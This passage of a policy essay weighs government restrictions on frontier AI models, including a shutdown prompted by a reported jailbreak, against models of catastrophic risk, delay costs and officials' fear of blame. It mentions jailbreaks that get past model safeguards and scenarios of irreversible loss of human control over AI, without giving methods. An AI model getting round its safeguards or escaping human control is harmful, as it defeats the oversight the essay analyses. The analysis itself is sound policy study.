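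The simplest explanation is that the government had no procedure. Both restrictions began in June, while agencies were still working out the framework. Developers and governments also had no agreed scale for rating the seriousness of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Without such a scale, an official who receives an alarming report has little basis for choosing between a phone call and a shutdown. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they require and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion.

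All of this is consistent with fear of blame, and an official with no procedure to point to would have more reason to fear it. Lutnick wanted every part of the government to approve GPT-5.6, which would spread the responsibility if something went wrong, but a careful official would want the same thing. Neither case has produced an admission of that fear like the one Miller reported from his supervisor over human insulin.

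### What a legal process would bring to light

Companies and critics have asked for a process set by statute. Anthropic objected to the shutdown but said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but considers the present system worse, because a formal agency would at least have to publish its reasons and hear objections. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained of an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. In June, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework.

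If officials had to write down their reasons before restricting a model, they would need to state the harm they feared and how much the model added to what people could already do. Someone would then have had to check, before the shutdown, whether weaker models could match Fable's results, which might have taken only a day or two. Officials could also record whom the restriction would affect and what those people would use instead.

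Deadlines would make slow reviews visible but could also cause hurried approvals, as the FDA's deadlines may have done after 1992. Their effect would depend largely on whether a company could release its model if a deadline passed without a decision. If so, officials would have to act to stop the release, but otherwise they could delay it by doing nothing.

An ordinary court appeal would have done little for Anthropic or OpenAI, because both restrictions ended before a court was likely to reach a final decision. A useful appeal would have to produce a ruling within days, perhaps from a panel cleared to see classified evidence. Even then, companies might hesitate to appeal. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it lost Fable, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale.

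Appeals would also introduce their own bias. A developer whose model is wrongly blocked is an identifiable victim with lawyers, and it will appeal. Nobody is likely to appeal when officials wrongly allow a model, because the future victims don't know who they are. A fair process might therefore let other people give evidence on both sides, such as hospitals that want the model for defense and network operators who would have to deal with the attacks.

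Staged access could give officials information they now lack. If 20 or 100 organizations use a model for two weeks, officials can find out how many software flaws they repaired and how much working time they saved, then estimate what everyone else is missing. They can also watch for misuse. But trusted partners are a poor sample. They are unlikely to attack anyone, so a preview without misuse reveals little about what criminals would do, and their security teams may get much more from the model than an ordinary user would. A preview can also make a restriction look smaller than it is, because the company has announced the model but almost nobody can use it. OpenAI did not name the organizations on its list, which made it hard even to ask who had been left out.

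### Europe's threshold

The European Union designates models in a more predictable way. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The company has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Once the Commission has formally designated a model, the company must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

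Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and more models exceed a fixed threshold every year. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and the best models have long since overtaken. If "systemic risk" means unusual danger compared with what is already available, the rule clearly covers too many models.

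Those false alarms do much less harm than a shutdown, though, because a designated model can still go on sale. Its developer has to test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Suppose these duties do 1 unit of harm on the scale used earlier and prevent half of a harm of 100. They are then worth imposing on any model with more than a 2% chance of being harmful, while blocking the model would be right only above 20%. A regulator could therefore designate many safe models without over-designating, as long as designation required only modest precautions.

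Companies' challenges to the presumption could help measure over-designation, but the share that succeed, and the reasons, are more informative than the number of challenges. Frequent successful challenges would mean that the threshold is too low. Few challenges could mean that the Commission is designating the right models, but also that the duties are too light to be worth disputing, or that companies like the label because it implies that their models are among the most powerful.

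### When companies designate their own models

Companies made similar decisions before governments did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them under its own rules, but it applied them as a precaution because it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having high capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

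Each company thus designated a model on the basis of doubt, but still released it and mainly restricted dangerous requests. An official who blocked a model on the same basis would look like the timid regulator in the critics' argument. When Anthropic's researchers tested an early version of their protective classifiers in 2025, it refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260. It also needed about 24% more computing power, which is a larger burden. Accepting these burdens to reduce a small chance of a biological attack looks reasonable, so neither designation is good evidence of over-designation.

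Companies also have different incentives from officials. A company that blocks too much loses customers to its rivals, so at least some of its restriction errors hurt its own business. It may still be too cautious if it fears a scandal, or too lax if most of the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers. It may also benefit from announcing that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. The NSA's director has no customers to lose, and these differences make a company's designation hard to compare with one by the director.

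### How many cases it would take

The Fable shutdown is the best candidate for a restriction error. On the public evidence, the government took a model from all its users because of a technique that gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The GPT-5.6 delay is a weaker candidate because it was shorter and OpenAI might have spent part of that time testing anyway. But one error would not prove over-designation, since even a perfectly fair regulator will sometimes restrict a safe model.

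Suppose a fair regulator restricts only models with a 30% chance of being harmful, and a fearful one also restricts many safer models, so that the average risk among those it restricts is only 5%. Suppose too that we could find out which restricted models were harmful. The chance that two of them would both be safe is 49% for the fair regulator and 90% for the fearful one. Two safe models out of two would therefore be weak evidence that a regulator was fearful, since a fearful regulator is less than twice as likely as a fair one to produce that result. It is about 21 times as likely to produce ten out of ten.

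In practice, we can learn even less than this from two cases. The same administration made both decisions within two weeks, and the first probably influenced the second. We also can't find out what the original models would have done. Fable returned with a new classifier, so even if nobody misuses it, that doesn't prove the June 9 version was safe. The public hears only about restrictions that a company announces or a source leaks, so the count would leave out any case where officials quietly persuaded a company to drop a feature or wait a month. It also leaves out models that officials examined and decided not to restrict.

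## Whether a risk of catastrophe justifies stricter decisions

Whether officials were too strict with Fable or GPT-5.6 depends on how much weight a possible catastrophe deserves. The threshold formula already partly accounts for this, because the acceptable risk falls as the potential harm grows. With a benefit of 25 and a harm of 100, release is right at any risk below 20%. If the harm is 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.025%. A regulator is therefore right to block models with a one in a thousand chance of such a disaster, even though nearly all the blocked models would have been safe.

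Some writers argue that decisions shouldn't be based on average outcomes when a mistake could end humanity. Others reply that delaying AI also leads to deaths, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could save so many lives that even a large risk is worth taking.

### A bet that could lose everything

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the history of nuclear power as one reason he was not fully convinced that AI would destroy the world. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were sure that they were saving the world by opposing nuclear power, but they made countries burn more fossil fuel. The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same year in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He accepts this criticism of nuclear regulation, and the similar criticism of drug regulation, because most technologies fail in limited ways and society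 can withstand some failures. He rejects it for AI because no gambler should stake everything on one bet, even a very good one.

The title refers to John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs who worked out in 1956 what share of their money gamblers should stake on a favorable bet for the money to grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, this share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a gambler who wins 60% of the time should stake 20% of the current total each round. After ten rounds with six wins, the most likely number, this gambler has 22% more money.

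Staking everything in each round produces a much higher average, 6.2 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from a 0.6% chance of winning ten times in a row and ending up with 1,024 times the starting sum. In the other 99.4% of cases, the gambler goes broke. Alexander argues that a technology that could kill everyone puts all of civilization at stake, so a high average payoff does not make it a good bet.

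The usual objection to Kelly's rule is that it maximizes the average logarithm of a gambler's money, which makes sense only for someone who values money that way. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is worth the same amount, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Abram Demski, in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, argues that nearly every argument for the rule depends on this assumption. Even over many bets, someone who wants the most money on average should stake everything every time, although ruin is almost certain.

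Kelly disagreed. In a passage quoted by creedofhubris, a professional gambler on an online forum, Kelly said that his reason for using logarithms "has nothing to do with the value function" a gambler attaches to money. He used them because they add up over repeated bets, so total growth over a long series becomes almost predictable. That is a good argument for a gambler with thousands of bets ahead, but it does not carry over easily to a single decision that could cause extinction.

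Another defense of Kelly's rule is that it gives the best median result. Demski points out that someone who cares only about the median ignores the worst 49% of cases. This defense would be a strange basis for caution about a rare catastrophe. Demski still considers the rule a decent rule of thumb, because people seem to value money roughly logarithmically.

The rule also forbids too much if we apply it literally to extinction. If losing everything is infinitely bad, no benefit can justify even a one in a billion chance of it. But humanity might also destroy itself without advanced AI, for instance through nuclear war or an engineered disease. Every option then looks infinitely bad, so the rule can't rank them. Alexander is right that later gains can't make up for extinction as they can for a bad drug, but we still have to compare probabilities.

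### Waiting before a step that cannot be undone

Economists have a more modest argument for caution that does not treat any loss as infinite. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when a step is irreversible and people may learn more later. Their example was the development of a natural area, but the reasoning also applies to publishing a model's weights.

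Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 100 if the model is safe and do harm of 1,000 if it isn't, and there is a 5% chance that it isn't. Releasing them now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 on average, which is better than never releasing them. Now suppose that waiting a year loses a tenth of the benefit but reveals whether the model is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5. If the year reveals nothing and the regulator then releases the weights, waiting is worth 35.5. Waiting is therefore better than releasing now if the year has more than a 19% chance of revealing whether the model is safe.

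Delay does irreversible harm too, since patients can die during the wait. But regulators can end a delay at any time, and they can't reverse the release of a model's weights once they have allowed it. The argument for waiting is therefore strong where research or testing is likely to produce an answer, and weak where nobody has a plan for using the time.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines how much a delay could improve safety. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay progress by no more than a year, so that a rival can't overtake. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At full speed, the leading company would need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75%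 chance of catastrophe on the way. These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements.

To stay below the ceiling, the company's safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about three months, and the whole task would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and at that minimum the company would have no computing power left for development.

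Gan finds a plan that works if safety research is somewhat more productive than that minimum. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original speed. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts development a year late can do the same work with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity at which the plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

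This is a worthwhile trade-off if the 75% figure is even roughly right. The scenario also shows two ways rules can fall short. A pause stops the danger from each step to a stronger model, but existing models stay in use and may still cause harm every month. A ceiling of 1% a month sounds strict but allows about an 11% chance of catastrophe a year.

Waiting can also give defenders a lead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyzes a period in which selected defenders get a model before its developer publishes the weights. If defenders need six months on average and might finish at any time, they have a 39% chance of being ready after three months, 63% after six months, and 86% after a year. Each extra month adds less protection than the one before, while the harm from delay in the analysis keeps rising at the same rate. The analysis also allows for adversaries getting the same abilities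 elsewhere, which would shorten the useful lead.

### Harms too large for an ordinary average

Another argument for strictness comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes can dominate a calculation of expected losses even when they are very unlikely. Whether they do depends on how quickly probability falls as harm grows. Suppose a harm of 100 has a probability of 1%, and each harm ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. The expected losses are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, which add up to about 1.1. If each larger harm is only ten times less likely, each one adds another 1, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call the second pattern a fat tail.

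Weitzman argued that ignorance itself produces fat tails. With little data, nobody can rule out that the world is much more dangerous than it looks, so anyone estimating the risk honestly has to leave some probability for extreme outcomes. Adding the common assumption that a loss hurts more the less people have left, he concluded that society might be willing to pay almost anything to avoid the worst. The argument seems to suit frontier models, since no one has data on AI catastrophes. Weitzman mentioned runaway computer systems as another possible source of disaster.

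The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result needs special assumptions, above all that the loss from a catastrophe has no limit. People accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits, which suggests that they put a finite value on survival. Robert Pindyck added that if the loss has a limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. In 2015 Pindyck and Ian Martin considered a society facing several possible catastrophes. It can't spend almost everything it has on avoiding each one, and it may be right not to prevent some of them, even if preventing any one would be worthwhile by itself.

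Weitzman accepted that the loss must have some limit, but noted that the answer then depends heavily on where an analyst sets it. For extinction, counting only the eight billion people alive today and valuing each life at the $2.1 million that Mulligan used for COVID victims gives a loss of about $17 quadrillion. The loss could be thousands of times larger if future generations also count. The benefits of AI may also have a fat tail, which Weitzman's argument does not account for.

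### The people who die while others wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the critics' concern about delay to its extreme. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from aging and diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His concern about going too slowly surprised many of his readers, because he had helped make human extinction a subject of academic study.

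Bostrom counts only people now alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching whenever

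(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If life after success were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

These limits come from a model in which people either launch now or never launch. In a second model, Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of annihilation starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers it by two percentage points, to 18%. But if people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also about two points. The gains from waiting barely exceed the losses at the start and soon fall below them, so the best time to launch is after about eight months, when the risk is still almost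 19%.

In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay rises to 2.6 years if people count each future year as worth 3% less than the one before, because the centuries after a successful launch then matter less. If the initial risk is only 1%, the paper recommends launching at once unless safety research removes about 99% of the remaining risk each year. When research is very slow, waiting gains little, so the paper also favors launching early unless the risk is very high.

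Bostrom's lesson is to develop the technology quickly and slow down at the end, because researchers can probably learn most about safety once they have the finished system and can test it directly. If the risk is 20% today, the best plan in seven of his eight scenarios is to pause for between about four months and a little over a year after the system is finished and before full deployment. He says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

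### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom excludes future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work made them central to the debate about extinction. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept a substantial chance of everyone's death in exchange for a very long life, and wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first.

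In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They believe superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, and they suggest other routes to longer life: gene therapy, cancer vaccines, AI built for narrow medical purposes, and preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them. Brain preservation is speculative, but the others are already under way.

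The table shows how much these objections matter by changing Bostrom's assumptions one at a time. Each row starts with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The first two delays are Bostrom's, and the other three use his method with one assumption changed.

| Assumption | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Success raises life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 15% |
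| Without superintelligence, better medicine gives people 100 years | 8.6 years | 8% |
| Success raises life expectancy only to 60 years | 10.8 years | 6% |
| Future generations together count nine times as much as the people now alive | 26 years | 1% |

When the choice is between now and never, better medicine lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. But it makes waiting much safer for people now alive, so the best delay becomes more than ten times as long. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against aging, or even the prospect of one, would be a reason to wait longer.

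Counting future generations makes the largest difference. A delay of a few years would have little effect on people living centuries from now, whereas extinction would mean they never exist. The last row assumes that safety research continues to make progress for 26 years, which might not happen. It also assumes that people who do not yet exist have a claim to be born, or at least that their absence is a loss, which philosophers dispute. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against the idea that the risk of extinction exempts AI from ordinary policy analysis.

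A reader who cares at all about humanity surviving beyond the present generation should therefore reject the eight-month figure. But even in the last row, the best plan is to launch eventually, with some risk remaining, so it does not follow that any chance of extinction outweighs any benefit to people alive today.

### Economists on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice with money as the main benefit. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), society can use an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones asks how long society should use it before stopping for good.

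In this model, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's income, because the growth in income is ten times the risk of death. Jones estimates that Americans now value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. As people grow richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

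| How quickly extra money loses its value | Years of use | Income at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling is worth the same) | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Faster | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| Faster still | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth five times a year's income. It is already worth more than that, so they should never start. A seemingly small disagreement about the risk can therefore change the answer from 40 years of use to none.

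The first row uses the same logarithmic scale as Kelly's rule. Under Kelly's rule, no chance of ruin would be acceptable, but here society accepts a one in three chance of extinction. The results differ because Jones counts death as a large but finite loss, while a gambler who runs out of money has lost infinitely much on Kelly's scale. The disagreement is therefore about how bad extinction is, which a betting formula can't settle.

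Jones then allows AI to prolong life as well as raise incomes. As Bostrom notes, people will then accept much more risk, because they are trading some years of life for others, and extra years lose value more slowly than extra money. The case for speed therefore depends much more on medical progress than on economic growth. In 2025 Jones also considered spending money on safety instead of stopping AI development. American agencies commonly value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. Jones concluded that large spending on AI safety could be justified even if future generations are given no weight.

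Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models how fast a technology should spread when it might cause a disaster. In the model, each part of the economy can switch to a more productive technology, but some parts will be unable to switch back if it turns out to be dangerous. People become more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Unregulated companies adopt it too fast because much of the damage would fall on others.

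Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster improvement also increases what society could lose by adopting it before learning whether it is safe. This goes against the critics' usual assumption that a more useful product should reach people sooner.

The result depends on people learning about the danger while adoption is still limited. Joshua Gans showed in 2025 that if they learn mainly from use, as supporters of approving and learning believe, faster adoption can be better, particularly when it is reversible. Each view may be right about different harms. Wide use of a chatbot will reveal that it gives bad medical advice, but nobody would want to find out that way whether a model can help someone start a pandemic. Gans mentions work by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026),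 who find that when nobody knows how society will learn, a limit on the speed of adoption that adapts to new evidence gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

### Objections to planning for the worst case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later oversaw the review of federal regulations for President Obama, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle contradicts itself. If governments must avoid anything that might cause a disaster, they must also avoid regulations that might cause one. Blocking a drug may kill patients, and blocking nuclear power may worsen climate change. The principle seems clear only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Sunstein also warned that people frightened by a vivid outcome tend to ignore how unlikely it is.

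With AI too, both continuing and pausing development carry dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, which would make AI progress more sudden afterwards. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to try again when one was needed. No probabilities are attached to these dangers, or to many of the dangers they are meant to balance, so a regulator can't assume that they cancel out.

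In later work, Sunstein accepts planning for the worst when the worst outcome would be catastrophic, nobody can estimate its probability, and avoiding it would mean giving up relatively little. Requiring a company to guard its model's weights against theft could meet all three conditions, but stopping AI development for decades would not meet the third.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are skeptical of many predictions about AI, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have no good basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. AI-caused extinction has no comparable past events and no accepted theory, so a forecast is mostly a feeling expressed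 as a number. It is also almost impossible to check whether someone is good at predicting very rare events.

Forecasts of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. If a stricter policy were justified only when the risk exceeded 1%, the two estimates would support opposite decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help under many assumptions, such as better defenses against hacking and disease.

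A regulator shouldn't take away people's freedom because of a precise number that nobody can justify. But unreliable estimates do not show that the risk is low, and a regulator who allows a release has also made a judgment about that risk. It is more useful to ask how large the risk would have to be to justify a restriction, and then to look for evidence that it is above or below that level.

### One model and the whole technology

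Jones and Bostrom ask whether, or when, humanity should use a technology that could kill everyone. Officials who designate a model usually face a much smaller question, which is how much risk the model adds to what people can already do and how much of that added risk a restriction would remove. The value of a restriction is roughly the added risk multiplied by the share it removes and by the size of the harm.

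In the earlier example, the Fable shutdown had to make a $10 billion cyberattack about one percentage point less likely to justify its $95 million cost to users. If the danger was extinction, valued at a loss of $17 quadrillion, reducing its probability by one in 180 million would have been enough. Nobody can tell whether the shutdown reduced the chance of extinction by that much or increased it, even though such a low threshold seems to justify almost any restriction. The shutdown also took Mythos away from people who were using it to repair software.

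An official who relies on such tiny probabilities can defend any decision, so they should at least be able to explain how this model could lead to the catastrophe and why other models could not. If Anthropic's tests of the reported technique are right, the possibility of catastrophe adds little to the case for that shutdown, unless officials had good reason to fear a much more general weakness.

By comparison, suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of the first model able to guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. If publishing them adds a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, and further safety work before release would remove half of that risk, the work is worth about $850 billion on the same figures. That is hundreds of times the $1.5 billion that users lost in the earlier example, from a one-month delay to every leading model. Even if the estimate were a hundred times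 too high, the delay would still be worthwhile.

Small risks also add up. If 100 models each independently carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be almost 10%. A regulator who looked at each model separately might approve all of them without noticing the total. This is a good reason to limit the total risk, as Gan's ceiling does, and to count only the risk that each model adds. The tenth model with an ability that is already freely available may add almost none.

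Most designations so far have concerned hacking or help with weapons, and most of the harm officials feared would have been severe but limited. The ordinary formula works for these cases if officials use an honest estimate of the harm. Arguments about extinction matter more for a few decisions that could substantially change the total risk, such as whether a company may build a system far beyond existing ones or let AI systems design their successors with little supervision.

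## Whether officials who fear blame would guard against catastrophe

A small chance of catastrophe can justify strict decisions, which officials who fear blame already make. But their caution, however wasteful with ordinary models, may not protect everyone in the few cases that matter most, because their fear doesn't keep growing with the size of the possible harm. An official can lose a career only once, so a regulator whose mistake could kill a million people has little more to lose than one whose mistake could kill a thousand.

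### When blame stops growing

In the earlier example, the benefit was 25, the harm was 100, and the chance of blame was 0.9 for an approval error and 0.1 for a restriction error. The official therefore expected blame of 90 for releasing a harmful model and 2.5 for blocking a safe one, and released only models with a risk below 2.7%.

Now suppose that 90 is the most blame anyone can suffer. The official's threshold then stays at 2.7% for every harm above 100, while the right threshold, 25/(25 + *H*), keeps falling as the harm *H* grows.

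| Harm from a bad release | Right to release below | Official releases below | Size of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 10% | 5 times too strict |
| 100 | 20% | 2.7% | 7 times too strict |
| 900 | 2.7% | 2.7% | None |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 2.7% | 11 times too lax |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025% | 2.7% | About 1,000 times too lax |

Fear of blame can lead the same official to block a model that would benefit the public on average and allow one that would harm it. For example, one model has a 15% chance of doing harm of 100, and releasing it would bring the public an average net benefit of 6.25. The official blocks it because they expect blame of 13.5 for releasing it and only 2.1 for blocking it. Another model has a 1% chance of doing harm of 1,000,000, and releasing it would do the public an average net harm of almost 10,000. The official allows it because they expect blame of 0.9 for releasing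 it and 2.5 for blocking it.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured where the two thresholds cross for a real agency. The general pattern holds if officials care only about blame and if blame stops growing at some point while harm keeps growing.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Even a little conscience makes a large difference when the potential harm is very large. If the official also feels 1% of the public's losses from either kind of error, the threshold for a harm of 100 barely moves, from 2.7% to 2.9%. For a harm of 1,000,000, it drops to 0.027%, and the official is 11 times too lax instead of 1,000 times. An official who felt 10% of the public's losses would never be more than twice too lax, however large the harm. Most officials presumably care at least that much, if only because their own families would suffer in a catastrophe, so the thousandfold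 mistake is an extreme case. But conscience helps only if the official believes that the catastrophe could happen.

The problem gets worse because a catastrophe may come long after the decision that allowed it. Suppose the harm is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, and the official will serve for four more and escape all blame after leaving. Expected blame for a harmful release falls from 90 to 18, the threshold rises to 12%, and the official becomes too lax at any harm above 180 instead of 900. In practice the effect would be smaller, since a disaster can still ruin a former official's reputation. After human extinction, however, nobody would be left to blame anyone, so an official who cared only about blame would have no reason to refuse any model.

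The limit on blame also complicates the usual remedy for over-caution, which is to expose restriction errors. If the chance of blame were 0.9 for both kinds of error, the official would use the right threshold of 20% for a harm of 100, but would use the same threshold for a harm of 1,000,000, where it is 8,000 times too high. Exposing restriction errors would therefore improve decisions about most models but worsen decisions about the few that could cause a catastrophe.

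### Disasters outside an official's term

The federal judge Richard Posner made a similar argument about politicians in *Panic & predictability* (2006), a Jerusalem Post article in which he asked why governments had not prepared for the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If such a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills 2,500 a year on average, and sirens and lessons for coastal residents would have cost little by comparison. But the disaster probably won't come during any one politician's term, so doing nothing poses only a "truncated" risk to that politician's career. Posner added that officials with many duties ignore risks below a certain size, and that small countries hope larger ones will pay for protection.

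Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) applied this thinking to asteroid strikes, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One*, Parson's 2007 review of the book, gives an estimated average of 1,000 to 10,000 asteroid deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest strikes. Posner valued each life at $50,000 to show that precautions were worthwhile even at a very low figure. At that value, the expected loss from asteroids is $50 million to $500 million a year, while NASA was spending $4 million a year on mapping the dangerous ones. Parson found the case for paying more attention to these risks persuasive, but thought Posner's method was thin and unevenly applied. Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades away.

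The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener coined the term "tragedy of the uncommons" for societies' neglect of rare catastrophes. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) gives three main reasons for this neglect. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overlook disasters that have never happened. Their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. And the threat of punishment, like blame, loses its force when a disaster could ruin the people responsible or the institutions that would punish them. Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced.

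However, in a 2005 review of Posner's book, Wiener acknowledged research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others showing that people sometimes neglect routine dangers and exaggerate rare ones they dread. Institutions have also examined an extreme risk before anything went wrong. Around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was starting a new particle collider, some people feared it could create a "strangelet," a particle that would convert the Earth into a dense ball about 100 meters across. Most experts thought this was practically impossible, but the controversy led groups at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European laboratory, to estimate the risk. CERN's upper limit was 1 in 500 million a year and Brookhaven's was 1 in 500,000.

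With six billion people alive, Brookhaven's upper limit on the risk still allowed for an average of up to 12,000 deaths a year. The collider started anyway, and no strangelet has appeared. Public attention was enough to prompt an estimate of the danger, but the benefits of the experiments were harder to estimate, and Posner called his own figure for them a "wild guess."

The two sets of findings may be compatible because people's reactions change after a disaster. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research, reports that people prepare too little before a catastrophe and overreact afterwards, when vivid images make them overestimate the chance of another. Officials who follow public blame would then be too lax about a new kind of AI disaster until a smaller version of it happened, and too strict about it afterwards. This pattern would be tolerable if a smaller disaster always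 came before a catastrophic one.

### No credit for a disaster that never happened

Officials' incentives include credit as well as blame, but preventing a catastrophe may earn them little credit, because a prevented catastrophe is as invisible as a patient whom a delayed drug would have saved. Injuries abroad proved Frances Kelsey right about thalidomide, but if an official prevented a global disaster, no other country would have suffered it and shown that the official was right.

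The best-known test of whether voters give credit for prevention is Healy and Malhotra's (2009) study of natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. It followed the same counties over time and allowed for national trends, to test whether the president's party did better in a county after spending there rose.

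Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage before the next election and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about 16 times as much on relief. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief had grown partly because critics of the response to events such as Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims afterwards.

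Preparedness spending also shifted toward the most recent kind of disaster. Spending on preparing for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. In the later period, a large new program of grants to fire departments, created mostly because of terrorism, raised total preparedness spending to $3.55 per person. We would expect this pattern if officials guard against the kind of disaster for which the public last blamed somebody.

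Voters may fail to reward preparedness because they don't want it or because they don't notice it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue for the second explanation in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In two large national surveys, most people supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and they favored imaginary candidates who spent on prevention over those who spent on relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. The paper also cites a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

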